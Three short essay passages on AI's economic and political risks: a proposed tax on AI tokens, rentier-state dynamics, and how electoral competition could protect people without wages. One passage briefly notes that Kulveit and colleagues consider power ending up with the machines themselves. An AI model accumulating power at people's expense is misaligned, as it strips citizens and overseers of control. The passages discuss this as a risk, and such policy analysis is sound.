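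*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, because legislators who still depend on working voters have good reason to please them.

The tax would also make governments rely more on AI for their income, which is how rentier states come about. But a government whose citizens earn no wages will have to tax machines or their owners in any case, so this is a reason not to count on the tax alone to preserve democracy, rather than a good argument against it. The evidence from oil suggests that such income does the least harm where voters could already hold the government to account before the money arrived.

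Many people who worry about AI expect power to end up with the few people who own or command the machines, not with the machines themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possible. The difference may be small at first for a family that has lost its wages, but it matters more for which remedies might help. Better methods of making AI obey its operators would do nothing against operators who wanted to ignore everyone else, and could strengthen their position.

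The members of a human elite compete with each other, and people without work could use that weakness. Nineteenth-century politicians sometimes extended the vote because they hoped the new voters would support their party. Where elections decide who governs, every party needs voters, and a vote from someone who has never had a job counts as much as any other. Parties' need for votes doesn't depend on labour, so AI would not remove it directly. It lasts as long as governments that lose elections have to leave office, and so far it has been people, in the courts, the civil service and the army, who have made them leave.
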